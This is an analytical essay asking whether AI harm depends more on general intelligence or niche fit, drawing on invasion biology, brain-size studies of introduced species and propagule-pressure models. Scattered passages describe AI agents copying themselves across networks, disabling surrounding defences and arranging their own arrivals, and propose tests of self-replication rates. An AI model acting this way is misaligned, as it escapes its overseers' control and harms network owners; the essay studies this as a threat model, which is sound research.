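# Niche fit versus general intelligence as the driver of harm from autonomous systems

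## The question and the ideas behind it

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe centre on general intelligence, the ability to reach goals across many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. These accounts hold that a system with far more of this ability than people have would outplan them. It would anticipate attempts to switch it off, acquire resources in ways nobody had thought to prevent, and pursue its goals whether or not humans survived. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) write in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* that extinction could follow from "uncontrollable, indifferent cognitive superiority", without any malice.

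Invasion biology, the study of species that spread in places where they did not live before, has documented many cases of destruction that involved no planning. Kudzu, a climbing vine with no nervous system, was introduced to the southeastern United States as an ornamental plant and now blankets trees and shrubs there. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, groups it with zebra mussels and feral pigs in the small class of introduced species that overrun their new surroundings and do great harm to the economy and to other species. An explanation of kudzu's success has to include how the vine grows, how much of it people planted and what in the new place failed to hold it back, but it does not have to include intelligence.

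An autonomous system is software or a machine that acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The term covers AI agents and also self-spreading malware, which may be very simple. If harm from such systems rises over some period, the cause could be that they became more capable in general or that they encountered an opening that suited them.

A rising count of incidents does not show what is causing the harm. While developers make AI models more capable, businesses also connect those models to more accounts, code and payment systems, and run many more copies of them. Any of these changes could raise the count. Ecologists face a similar problem. Pearson warns that the number of species people bring to a site can vary with the site's other features, so a place may look open to invasion merely because more species have arrived there.

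### General intelligence

The most precise definition of general intelligence in wide use comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions that psychologists had proposed over a century and looked for the common core, which they found to be the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent, in their framework, sends actions to an environment and gets back observations together with a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. A maze is an environment, and so is a card game or a stock market. The goal sits inside the environment, since the environment determines what earns reward. The score of an agent, written π, is then

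$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The formula is a weighted sum over every environment μ in the set E, which contains all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in one environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments dominate the score, though every environment has some weight. An environment with a ten-bit description gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit description gets about one in a million.

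Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its V is very high in chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long description, and Deep Blue achieves next to nothing in every other environment. It therefore scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation. Legg and Hutter also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

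The weighting is contested. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without those weights, someone has to choose others, and two agents with different strengths may change places in the ranking. The score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer a definition and leave practical tests to later work. Evaluators of AI models instead measure general capability, meaning performance across many unrelated tests, which are a finite sample of environments chosen by people.

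A superintelligence lies at the far end of the scale. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to dealing with people and judging wisely. This definition compares the intellect with people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

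Neither definition refers to spreading, multiplying or lasting. Legg and Hutter note in passing that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. They also separate intelligence from success on a given occasion, with a story about a man who gives a player a banknote each time the player answers "yes". On the thirteenth round, without warning, he shoots the player for answering "yes". An intelligent player has learned the pattern by then and dies, while a very dull one may answer "no" and live. Intelligence concerns how well an agent's choices can be expected to turn out across many environments, which is separate from how well things go in one particular environment. Ecologists have their own terms for the latter.

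### The niche

A niche is the set of conditions and resources in which a population can sustain itself. Hutchinson (1957) formalized the idea in *Concluding Remarks*, the closing paper of a symposium on animal populations. A species can survive and reproduce only within a certain range of temperatures, for example, and a certain range of moisture levels. If the two ranges are plotted on separate axes, they enclose an area, and each point in it is a state of the environment in which the species could persist indefinitely. A third variable turns the area into a volume, and including all the relevant variables gives a region in a space of many dimensions, which Hutchinson called the fundamental niche.

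Biologists have drawn such maps from measurements. Holt (2009), in *Bringing the Hutchinsonian niche into the 21st century*, describes an early study in which the ecologist Birch put grain beetles into containers at different temperatures and food moistures and estimated births and deaths in each. The line where births balanced deaths marked the edge of the niche, and it helped explain why one of the beetle species disappears towards Australia's dry interior.

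Other species usually occupy part of the space already. Hutchinson's realised niche is the part of the fundamental niche that a species keeps when a competitor is present. It includes the conditions that only that species can tolerate and whatever shared conditions it manages to hold. He illustrated this with two small freshwater crustaceans in the British Isles. *Gammarus pulex* has two or three times the reproductive potential of *Gammarus deubeni* and appears to win where both could live, but *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt and so keeps a refuge in brackish water. The example is good but not conclusive, since Hutchinson admitted that nobody could explain why *G. deubeni* was missing from some suitable, empty waters.

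He acknowledged several limits of the model. It treats every point inside the niche as equally good, although conditions near the edge are usually worse. It describes a single instant and handles only a few species at a time. It also assumes that every variable can be ordered along a line. That assumption is hard to meet for living things and would be harder to meet for software, where the relevant variables might include the type of operating system or the habits of a security team.

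Niche opportunity, which Shea and Chesson introduced in *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions* (2002), is the more useful idea for invasions. It shifts attention from what a species needs to what a place offers. They define it as the conditions that promote invasion, in terms of resources, natural enemies, the physical environment, their interactions, and how they vary in time and space. Disturbance can greatly increase niche opportunity. Fit and opportunity have to be considered together. *Potential niche expansion of the American mink invading a remote island*, a study of mink on a predator-free island, treats invasion success as depending on both the arriving species' niche and the opportunities it finds.

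The standard test of whether an opportunity exists for a newcomer is whether its population grows when rare, meaning that births exceed deaths when a few individuals are introduced among established residents. Holt writes the difference between births and deaths as a growth rate, r₀, and defines the niche as the set of environments where r₀ is zero or more. This definition differs slightly from Hutchinson's original one. Holt returns to the difference in a later essay, *Reflections on an essential but elusive ecological metaphor*, which contrasts Hutchinson's 1957 account of where a population persists with his 1978 account of how fast it grows.

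The two criteria can give different results in either direction. Many species suffer from an Allee effect, in which individuals do better in larger groups, for instance because mates are easier to find. When the effect is strong, a small group dies out in a place where a large one would survive. Holt therefore separates the "establishment niche", where a population can grow from very low numbers, from the "population persistence niche", where it can last once it has passed some threshold. A population can also grow from low numbers in a place where it cannot last. Reindeer introduced to St Matthew Island, which had plenty of food and no predators, multiplied quickly, ate the food and died out.

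### Intelligence, breadth and fit

Arguments about invaders, whether living or artificial, tend to confuse three properties: general intelligence, niche breadth and niche fit. Niche breadth is the range of environments in which a population can sustain itself. Niche fit is how well a system's traits match a particular environment, allowing it to grow there. Unlike breadth, which is a property of the species or system itself, fit can only be assessed once the environment is specified.

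Breadth and intelligence both involve doing well in many environments, so breadth is the property most easily mistaken for intelligence, but the two differ in their goals. In Legg and Hutter's sum, rewards differ between environments, and an agent scores well only if it can work out what is rewarded in each. A population with a wide niche succeeds at one thing, sustaining itself, and may do so just by being tough. A microbe that divides in hot, cold, acidic and salty water has great breadth, but it would do no better than chance if the reward came from getting through a maze. Niche fit resembles a single term of the sum, the value of V in one environment, with population growth as the only reward.

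Rats learn quickly, live in sewers, barns and seabird colonies, and multiply fast in many of these places. Their success is poor evidence in this debate because either general intelligence or niche fit could explain it. Orangutans are better problem-solvers by most measures, but they live wild only in forests on two islands. Even the rat's intelligence is hard to measure apart from its setting. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who used only lights would underrate them.

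A parasite that can live in only one host species is the opposite case. It has virtually no intelligence and almost no breadth, but it may fit its niche inside the host extremely well, and it can still do enormous damage. Holt notes that pathogens can drive their hosts extinct, particularly where the host is abundant, which is also where a newly arrived disease should grow fastest. The parasite then dies out too, because it has destroyed its own niche, so poor long-term survival doesn't guarantee low harm.

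Niche fit is different from narrow skill. Deep Blue was superb at chess and had very low general intelligence, but it had no niche in the ecological sense because no population of Deep Blues sustained itself. IBM built the machine, powered it and took it to its matches. A free chess engine that thousands of people download because it plays well comes nearer to having a niche, but it multiplies through its appeal to users, and its skill at chess matters only as far as users want it. An autonomous system's fit likewise depends on whatever keeps its copies running and adds more of them, such as unpatched computers for a piece of malware or paying customers for an AI agent.

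### From arrival to harm

An invasion has stages, and a cause that matters a great deal at one stage may hardly matter at another. In *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) divide the subject by stage, with separate themes for introduction, for establishment and spread, and for impact. The right-hand column below gives rough counterparts in software, to which findings about species may or may not apply.

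| Stage | In a species | In an autonomous system, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry individuals out of their native range, in ballast water or as garden plants | Someone copies or sends the system to a place where it has not run |
| Introduction | Individuals arrive and survive in the new place | A copy starts to run there |
| Establishment | The population sustains itself without further arrivals | Copies keep running, and replace losses, without outsiders relaunching them |
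| Spread | The population reaches new sites | Copies reach further machines, accounts or users |
| Impact | Other species, ecosystems or people suffer harm | People lose data, money, services or safety |

Pearson cites a rule of thumb that about a tenth of the species arriving in a new region survive there, a tenth of those form lasting populations, and a tenth of those become pests, which makes one pest per thousand arrivals. A later study of vertebrates found that about half passed each step, which makes one in eight. These figures vary too much to use for forecasting, but they show that an explanation of why a few species become pests must also explain why most do not.

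Musseau and colleagues avoid the word "invasive" in naming their themes because biologists disagree about its meaning. The Convention on Biological Diversity applies it only to non-native species that spread and threaten biodiversity, while others apply it to any species that spreads. The distinction between spread and impact matters even more with machines. A seed can do little harm before it has grown and multiplied, but a single AI agent with access to a hospital's records could do serious damage within an hour of starting, without ever becoming established.

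Biologists sort the causes of invasion into three groups: the invader's traits, propagule pressure and invasibility. Propagule pressure, in the definition given by *A conceptual map of invasion biology*, combines the number of individuals in each introduction with how often introductions happen. Invasibility is how open an environment is to newcomers, whatever the newcomer. Hui, Pyšek and Richardson (2023), in *Disentangling the relationships among abundance, invasiveness and invasibility in trait space*, tie the three together in an equation for how fast an introduced population changes:

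$$\dot{n} = \gamma + n \cdot f(x \mid E, S)$$

Here n is the size of the population and γ is the rate at which new individuals arrive, which represents propagule pressure. The function f is the newcomer's growth rate per individual while it is still rare. It depends on the newcomer's traits, x, given the physical environment, E, and the resident species, S. Hui and colleagues calculate f by taking how well the newcomer would do in the physical environment alone and adding the effect, helpful or harmful, of every resident species. Niche fit is the value of f for one set of traits in one place. Invasibility is the size of the region of possible traits for which f is positive in that place.

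Steady arrivals can make a population look fit for a place where it would die out on its own. Suppose ten individuals arrive each month in a place where the population would otherwise shrink by a tenth each month (γ = 10, f = −0.1). The population climbs towards 100 and stays there, since at that size ten arrivals balance ten losses. A visitor would see a thriving colony, but it would fade away once the arrivals stopped. Pearson concludes that people can control such a species by turning off the "propagule faucet", while a species with a positive f keeps growing even after arrivals stop. The software counterpart would be an agent that persists in some setting only because people keep restarting it.

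The equation has no separate term for general intelligence, but intelligence can be included in the list of traits, alongside speed, cost or tolerance of interruptions. Its effect on f may be large in some environments and zero in others. A capable system might also change the other terms, for instance by arranging its own arrivals or disabling the defences around it. Invaders without intelligence can do something similar. For example, Hui and colleagues say an invader can create openings by destabilising the community it enters.

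The three-way grouping is a convention, and other ecologists group the factors differently. *Mechanistic reconciliation of community and invasion ecology* (Latombe, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier scheme that also includes propagule pressure but divides the rest into physical and biological characteristics, which puts the invader's traits in the same category as the residents' traits. The hypotheses don't cleanly separate traits from surroundings either. Of the 39 major hypotheses that Musseau and colleagues classified, 34 concern what makes a species succeed and 23 concern what makes an ecosystem vulnerable, so at least 18 must address both.

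### Two tests

Two kinds of comparison can separate the causes. In a *fixed-environment test*, the researcher puts AI models with different levels of general capability into the same computer network, with the same tools, permissions, defences and number of attempts, and records which ones spread or do damage. In a *fixed-system test*, the researcher runs the same model in different surroundings, such as a well-defended network and a neglected one, or with and without access to a payment account. Both tests have to hold the number of copies and attempts constant, or the researcher could mistake the effect of propagule pressure for that of one of the other causes.

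Ecology has used both designs for a long time. Birch ran a fixed-system test, keeping the same beetle species in many combinations of temperature and moisture. Pearson describes a classic 1940 experiment that combined the two designs. Botanists took plants of one species from different elevations and grew them together in gardens at each elevation. Comparing plants within a garden shows the effect of the plant, and comparing gardens shows the effect of the place. The plants native to each elevation did better there than plants from other elevations, so no plant was best everywhere. The botanists might have concluded that one type was superior if they had planted only one garden.

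Fixed-environment tests are harder to run cleanly with AI models because nobody can raise a model's general capability without changing anything else. A newer model usually also has more practice at specific tasks, such as writing code or operating a browser. If it does better in a test network, the cause may be general ability or a closer match to that kind of network. Comparing models with similar general scores but different specialised training partly solves this problem. General ability will also appear to make no difference if the network is so well defended that every model fails, or so poorly defended that every model succeeds.

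The measured size of each effect also depends on how far the researcher varies each cause. Researchers who test ten nearly equal models in very different networks will find that the environment explains almost all the variation in harm, and they will find the opposite if the models are very unequal and the networks are similar. Hutchinson saw a similar problem among his colleagues. Laboratory workers held all but a few factors constant, while field workers stressed how much the environment keeps changing, and he suspected that these starting points often led them to interpret the data differently.

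When causes interact, even a perfect experiment may not yield a single figure for the importance of each. Suppose an older model copies itself in 2% of attempts on a defended network and 40% on a neglected one, while a newer model succeeds in 6% and 90%. The newer model's advantage is far larger on the neglected network in percentage points (50 against 4), but larger on the defended network as a ratio (three times the older model's rate, against a little over twice). How much of the harm is due to ability therefore depends on the environment and the measure used.

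### The main positions

The most common view in writing about AI catastrophe is that general intelligence is the main cause of harm, because a system with enough of it can make almost any environment suit it, much as humans did. The niche-fit view holds that harm depends on how well a system's particular traits match a particular setting, so a mediocre system in the right setting may do more damage than a brilliant one in the wrong setting. Others would look first at the environment, because some newcomer will sooner or later exploit a place with open resources and weak defences. There is also a case for looking first at propagule pressure, meaning how many organisms are introduced and how often. Pearson reports a proposal to make it the null model of invasion, which researchers must rule out before they credit traits or surroundings.

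A final view is that the causes interact. Hui and colleagues take this view of species, describing the outcomes and impacts of invasions as entangled in the relation between an invader's traits and the ecosystem it enters. People who take the same view of autonomous systems can still disagree about how the causes interact. General ability might multiply the damage wherever an opening exists and achieve little where none does, in which case closing openings would work against able systems as well as simple ones. Or, beyond some level, general ability might let a system make its own openings, and the state of the environment would matter less as ability grew.

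## Are more intelligent species better invaders?

For centuries people have introduced animals to new countries, deliberately or by accident, and records often show how many they released and whether a population survived. These introductions are a rough test of whether intelligence is a general advantage in unfamiliar surroundings. If it is, more intelligent species should have established themselves more often than less intelligent ones that arrived in similar numbers.

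### Brain size as a stand-in for intelligence

No one has given the same intelligence tests to hundreds of wild species, so most studies use brain size instead. Bigger animals have bigger brains whatever their abilities, so the useful measure is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than usual for its body size. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, compared 663 mammal species and found that brain mass rises with roughly the two-thirds power of body mass. A mammal eight times as heavy as another would therefore usually have a brain about four times as heavy. If its brain were five times as heavy, the species would count as large-brained for its size.

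Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so biologists have looked for a benefit that would offset this. One proposal, the cognitive buffer hypothesis, is that a large brain lets an animal cope with change by altering its behaviour, which is known as behavioural flexibility. An animal in a new country has to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. Sol and colleagues describe two ways in which flexibility could save a small population. It could turn a shrinking population into a growing one, for instance by helping animals discover what they can eat. It could also keep more adults alive, so that a population that grows on average is less likely to die out by chance.

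The first of these routes complicates the contrast between intelligence and niche fit, because intelligence would work by improving the species' fit. It would differ from other useful traits mainly by improving fit in many places at once.

Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence. A species may have a large brain because of the demands of processing vision or controlling movement. Brains of equal mass can also hold very different numbers of neurons. *Bird brains* describes cell counts in which songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. Sol and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each species only with others in its taxonomic order, so they never compared a deer with a bat.

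Behavioural flexibility is also a narrower idea than general intelligence, and *Food quality influences behavioural flexibility and cognition in wild house mice* notes that it need not involve demanding mental processes. Researchers have not settled whether animals have a general intelligence that shows up across unrelated tasks. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) describes this research as in its infancy and warns that the usual statistical methods can mislead when researchers apply them incorrectly. A large brain is also not the only way to live with change. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives grouse, which stay all year in cold, variable habitats, as an exception to the rule that birds in such places have relatively large brains.

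### Birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles

The first positive result came from birds introduced to New Zealand. After controlling for introduction effort (also called propagule pressure), Sol and Lefebvre (2000) found that species with relatively large brains were more likely to succeed. They also compared pairs of closely related species and found that the successful invaders had shown more foraging innovations, such as eating a new food, in their native regions. The inventive behaviour therefore came before the invasion.

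In *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments* (2005), Sol, Duncan and colleagues then widened the test to 645 introductions of 195 bird species around the world. Relative brain size again predicted establishment. Larger-brained birds also came up with more foraging innovations, and this seemed to account for their success better than explanations that did not involve cognition. The study did not control for how closely the new climate matched the birds' native one.

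Sol and colleagues had enough information on 66 mammal species. They left out introductions less than 20 years old, since some of those populations might still fail. Of 446 introductions, 343 (77%) produced a lasting population. The statistical model treated releases of related species, or releases into the same region, as partly overlapping evidence, so several deer introductions, for example, did not count as fully independent findings. It also accounted for the number of animals released, the range of habitats the species used, its diet and its number of offspring per year, among other things.

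Success was related to relative brain size but not to absolute brain mass. The p-value for relative brain size was 0.029 before the researchers added the other factors to the model and 0.005 afterwards. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none really existed.) The estimated effect was 1.94 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.64. A positive number means that the odds of establishment rise with relative brain size. The association was weaker but still held when the researchers removed the deer genus *Cervus*, which had been introduced most often, along with species that had been introduced only once.

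Amphibians and reptiles are a harder test, because they have smaller forebrains than birds and mammals and most biologists regard their behaviour as simpler. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) examined 561 introductions of 72 species in *Smart Moves*. They controlled for relatedness and for the number of separate attempts to introduce a species to an area, but not for climate or the number of offspring. Species with larger brains relative to body size were more successful in six of seven world regions, but less successful in Australasia.

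The pattern is less firm than the count of six regions out of seven suggests. In three of the six (Oceania, Indomalaysia and sub-Saharan Africa), the margin of error included zero. The data included only one failed introduction for Indomalaysia and two for sub-Saharan Africa, so there were very few failures to compare with the successes. In a separate analysis of 16 families, which did not depend on splitting the world into regions, larger-brained families also did better.

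Amiel and colleagues suggest that food is scarcer in Australasia, so the energy a large brain needs there outweighs its benefits. This is a plausible guess, but they made it after seeing the result. If it is right, the value of a large brain depends on the place, as the niche-fit view predicts. They are also cautious about calling the advantage intelligence. Amphibians and reptiles lack a direct counterpart to the mammalian forebrain, and larger brains may have helped them through sharper senses or better control of movement.

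Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, studied birds again with far more data, using behavioral innovation instead of brain size. They drew on a catalogue of more than 3,800 observations, from 204 ornithology journals, of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. For 247 introduced species, they compared the number of innovations with the share of introductions that had succeeded. This time the model included climate, along with founding population size, the number of alien groups already present, habitat breadth and reproduction.

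Innovation had the second-strongest effect, after founding population size. New techniques for finding and handling food had a stronger effect than new foods. Innovation records are better evidence of behavioural flexibility than brain size because they show what the birds did. But the catalogue counts reports, and a bird that lives near many ornithologists will be reported more often than an equally inventive bird in a remote forest. Species that have settled in several countries also have more people watching them, so successful invasion could raise the innovation count. Wang and Liu do not describe any correction for how closely each species was observed.

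Their data also pose a problem for the earlier work. Among the 144 species with known brain sizes, brain size and innovation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). This simple correlation did not account for relatedness among species, so it does not overturn the 2005 result. But two supposed measures of the same ability can evidently each predict establishment and yet be unrelated to each other in a sample of introduced birds, so at least one of them is probably measuring something else.

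### Fish, parrots and skinks

The ecologist John Drake tested whether the brain-size pattern extended to fish, using 133 introductions of 17 species. According to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*, he found that fish that guard their eggs or bear live young were more likely to establish themselves, while brain size made no difference. Species with more offspring did worse. The study is good evidence that parental care helps, but with only 17 species it could easily have missed a moderate effect of brain size.

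Parrots seem to be a good test of the intelligence hypothesis because they are famous problem-solvers and many escaped pets have founded colonies in cities. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* (Dickinson, Young and colleagues, 2023) covers 73 species that birdwatchers had seen in the contiguous United States, about a third of which breed there. Species with relatively large brains were no more likely to breed there (p = 0.34). The only clear predictor was how long ago people had first recorded the species (p = 0.002).

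Dickinson and colleagues call their model cursory. Their analysis of brain size excludes nine of the 25 breeding species because their data have no brain measurements for them, a gap they do not discuss. Six of the nine belong to one genus, *Psittacara*, which includes the red-masked parakeets of San Francisco. The analysis also does not account for how many birds of each species escaped.

A more general reason to expect weak results from parrots is that they all have large brains for their size, so a study confined to them cannot show whether having a parrot's brain is better than having a pigeon's. The same caution applies to a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens listed in *How to behave when marooned*, in which brain size did not predict which species had colonised islands. Differences in ability might matter a good deal when comparing a crow with a quail, but hardly at all when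 comparing two species of crow.

Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014) instead tested animals directly in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, using two small Australian lizards that live in the same suburban gardens. The delicate skink has established populations in New Zealand, Hawaii and Lord Howe Island, while the common garden skink has established none abroad. Inspectors in New Zealand have found both species in imported goods, so both have had chances to invade.

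Bezzina and colleagues put 16 lizards of each species through a Y-shaped maze once a day for 15 days, with a cricket always in the same arm. Both species reached the cricket faster as the days went by, but neither became more likely to turn the right way at the fork. They got faster because they froze less. The non-invasive skink was quicker throughout, while the invasive skink, which prefers cover, froze for longer in the open maze. The difference in speed disappeared once the researchers accounted for time spent motionless.

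Neither species learned that task, so it can't show which learns better. *Cognitive processes are robust to early environmental conditions in two lizard species* (2025) gives a more informative comparison, although it was a study of the effects of stress hormones and egg temperature. Recio, Leibold and colleagues trained young lizards of the same two species to pick the coloured ramp that held an accessible cricket, with one trial a day for 35 days, and the species learned at similar rates. This pair offers no sign that the invader is cleverer, but two species can't settle the general question because they differ in many ways besides intelligence. Bezzina and colleagues mention another explanation for the invasion, which is that the delicate skink explores more and hides more, and so may stow away in cargo more often.

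*Trained quantity discrimination in the invasive red-eared slider* cites other direct tests in which two notorious invaders, the common myna and the grey squirrel, showed better cognitive skills than native counterparts. These comparisons are relevant to how an invader might compete with the animals it meets, but they can't explain why it succeeded where other introduced species failed, because they don't include the species that failed. It is also unclear whether the skills came before the invasion. *Cognitive Performance of Wild Eastern Gray Squirrels* points out that the squirrels' skill at getting food out of unfamiliar containers may be an old characteristic of the species or may have developed while they were establishing themselves in a new place.

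### Numbers, breadth and breeding

Even where brain size has an effect, other factors may have larger ones. In the mammal study by Sol and colleagues, the estimates for brain size (1.94) and the number of animals released (0.94) cannot be compared directly because they are in different units. The evidence for an effect was stronger for the number released (p < 0.0001) than for brain size. For birds, Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020), in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed data that two other researchers had used to deny any effect of founding population size, and found a strong one.

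The role of reproduction is more disputed. Sol and colleagues found that the number of offspring per year made no difference to mammals' invasion success. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, reached the opposite conclusion with more species and a fuller family tree. They studied introduction by people (172 of 518 species), establishment (149 species with a known outcome) and spread (74 species that could go on to spread). Each extra offspring per litter raised the relative probability of establishment by 3.8% and of spread by 4.9%. A long reproductive life helped establishment a little. They did not test brain size, so their results don't show whether it would still have an effect after accounting for litter size.

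Some of the disagreement comes from how each team counted success. Sol and colleagues scored every introduction separately. Capellini and colleagues counted a species as successful if it had succeeded anywhere at least once, and measured introduction effort by the number of places where people had released it. That method itself produces part of the link between effort and success. If every release had a 50% chance of succeeding, a species released in one place would count as successful 50% of the time, and a species released in five places would count as successful 97% of the time.

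Capellini and colleagues found that people had mostly introduced mammals with large, frequent litters and long reproductive lives, perhaps because hunters and farmers want animals that multiply. Slow breeders are therefore scarce in the data, so comparisons among introduced species will tend to understate how much fast breeding matters. This is less of a problem for brain size, because the mammals Sol and colleagues studied had brains typical of mammals in general.

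Niche breadth predicts invasion success less well than its reputation suggests. Sol and colleagues counted how many of nine habitat types each species uses, from coasts and bogs to farmland and towns. Species that used more types were somewhat more successful, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). Wang and Liu found no clear effect in birds. They suggest that breadth may overlap with innovation, which would have made the two effects hard to separate in their model. A bird might live in many habitats because it is inventive, or people might see it doing new things because it lives in many habitats.

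The studies so far contain little information about how well a species suited the place where it was released. Sol and colleagues used only a rough measure, whether the animals came from the same broad region of the world, and it made no difference. In *Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals*, Broennimann, Petitpierre and colleagues (2021) measured the fit much more precisely for 979 introductions of 173 mammal species. They mapped the range of climates where each species is native and calculated how far inside or outside that range each release site lay.

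Sites well inside the range had more successes. On a common scale, the effect of climate match was 0.31 and that of the number of animals released was 0.56, though both estimates had wide margins of error. The effects of litter size and other breeding traits were less certain. Niche fit also includes food and enemies, so 0.31 probably understates its full effect. Climate match was far from decisive, since about a quarter of all the introductions succeeded at sites outside the species' home climate. Broennimann and colleagues think most of those populations were in conditions that the species could always have tolerated, but that competitors had kept it out of those conditions at home.

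| Study | Intelligence | Numbers introduced | Match to the new climate | Habitat breadth | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and colleagues, mammals | Brain size helps | Help | No effect of shared region | Weak evidence that it helps | No clear effect |
| Wang and Liu, birds | Innovation helps | Help, the strongest effect | Helps | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Capellini and colleagues, mammals | Not tested | Help | Not tested | Not tested | Large litters help |
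| Broennimann and colleagues, mammals | Not tested | Help, the strongest effect | Helps | Not tested | Uncertain |

As the empty cells show, none of the four studies put brain size, a precise measure of climate match and a full set of breeding traits into one model, so they cannot show whether intelligence or niche fit matters more for mammals. Wang and Liu come closest for birds. They found that innovation had a somewhat larger effect than climate match, though the doubt about uneven reporting still applies.

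All of this work also depends on records of failed introductions, which are scarce. About four-fifths of the introductions in the databases succeeded, compared with roughly half at each step of an invasion for vertebrates, as reported by Pearson. Broennimann and colleagues note that 88% of the mammal introductions were deliberate and that people who released animals probably avoided unsuitable climates. When animals arrive by accident and die out, usually nobody notices. The traits that help accidental arrivals survive might differ from those that help animals released by people who wanted them to thrive.

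### Which invasions the evidence covers

The evidence supports a modest advantage for large-brained or inventive species among introduced birds and mammals, a less certain one among amphibians and reptiles, and none so far among fish. This advantage is in establishment and may not extend to spread. Capellini and colleagues found that in mammals, litter size mattered for both establishment and spread, while a long reproductive life mattered only for establishment. The brain-size studies did not cover what happened after establishment.

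Vertebrates are also a small part of the invasion problem. Insects have brains, but comparing deer with rabbits does not help predict which beetles will succeed. One study of a fruit fly suggests that better learning does not explain its success as an invader. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compared flies from invaded and native regions on a task in which females chose where to lay eggs. The introduced flies laid more eggs but were no better at learning where to put them. Microbes and plants such as kudzu have no brains, so brain size cannot explain their success.

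These studies also don't measure how much harm a species does. They count any lasting population as one success, so the European starling and the red-masked parakeet would score the same. Dickinson and colleagues note that starlings cause significant damage to crops in North America, whereas the ecological effects of naturalised parrots appear to be minor so far, and San Francisco has made the red-masked parakeet its official animal.

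## How numbers and repeated attempts affect success

Wang and Liu (studying birds) and Broennimann and colleagues (studying mammals) both found that the number of animals released affected establishment more than anything else they measured. Part of the reason is that when enough newcomers arrive, at least one can be almost certain to succeed, even if each is poorly equipped and very likely to fail.

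### The basic formula

Suppose that N individuals arrive somewhere and that each has the same chance, p, of founding a population that lasts. Each one fails with probability 1 − p. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

The National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter on organisms released in ships' ballast water, starts from this formula. If p is 0.01, the chance that at least one arrival succeeds is about 10% for ten arrivals, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. A researcher who watched only ten arrivals would probably see all ten fail and might conclude that the species was harmless.

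When each arrival has a small chance of success, doubling the number of arrivals has almost the same effect as doubling that chance. If ten arrivals each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. It rises to 18.3% if each arrival's chance doubles and to 18.2% if the number of arrivals doubles. An observer who saw only the rise in success could not tell whether the arrivals had become better or more numerous. The effects differ more when each arrival's chance is large. For a single arrival with a 40% chance, doubling the chance gives 80%, while adding a second arrival gives 64%.

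The formula depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If an AI agent tries the same known flaw on 300 computers that all run the same patched software, every attempt will fail, and the last 299 add nothing to its chances. Attempts on 300 computers that differ in their software and their owners' habits are much closer to independent.

### Evidence from introduced species

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 96 reported relationships between propagule pressure and establishment from 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The average effect was clearly positive, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, and was similar in small field plots and worldwide surveys. Cassey and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

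Eleven of the studies were experiments in which researchers set the number of founders. In these, ten times as many founders meant about 11 times the odds of establishment. For example, if ten founders had a 25% chance, 100 would have a chance of about 79%. The chance of establishment rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders. Below that range most populations failed, and by 100 the average chance was close to its maximum. Cassey and colleagues conclude that preventing an invasion by limiting the number of founders requires keeping it below ten.

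The effect seemed weaker in plants, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a partner. It was also weaker in analyses that included other explanations for success. Cassey and colleagues explain this partly on statistical grounds, but they also think that numbers sometimes reflect other causes, such as how many offspring a species has.

Two critics dispute the effect. They looked separately at releases of two to ten birds and found that success did not rise with numbers in that range. Blackburn and colleagues reply that nearly all such releases have a low chance of success, so their success rates should differ little. The critics also worried about how the records combine several releases of one species. If people send more birds to places where earlier ones are doing well, success will lead to large numbers as well as result from them. Blackburn and colleagues point to an earlier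 analysis in which early success did not consistently lead to further releases, and to the experiments, which cannot have this problem. Records of AI incidents could easily have it, since people run more copies of an agent that works.

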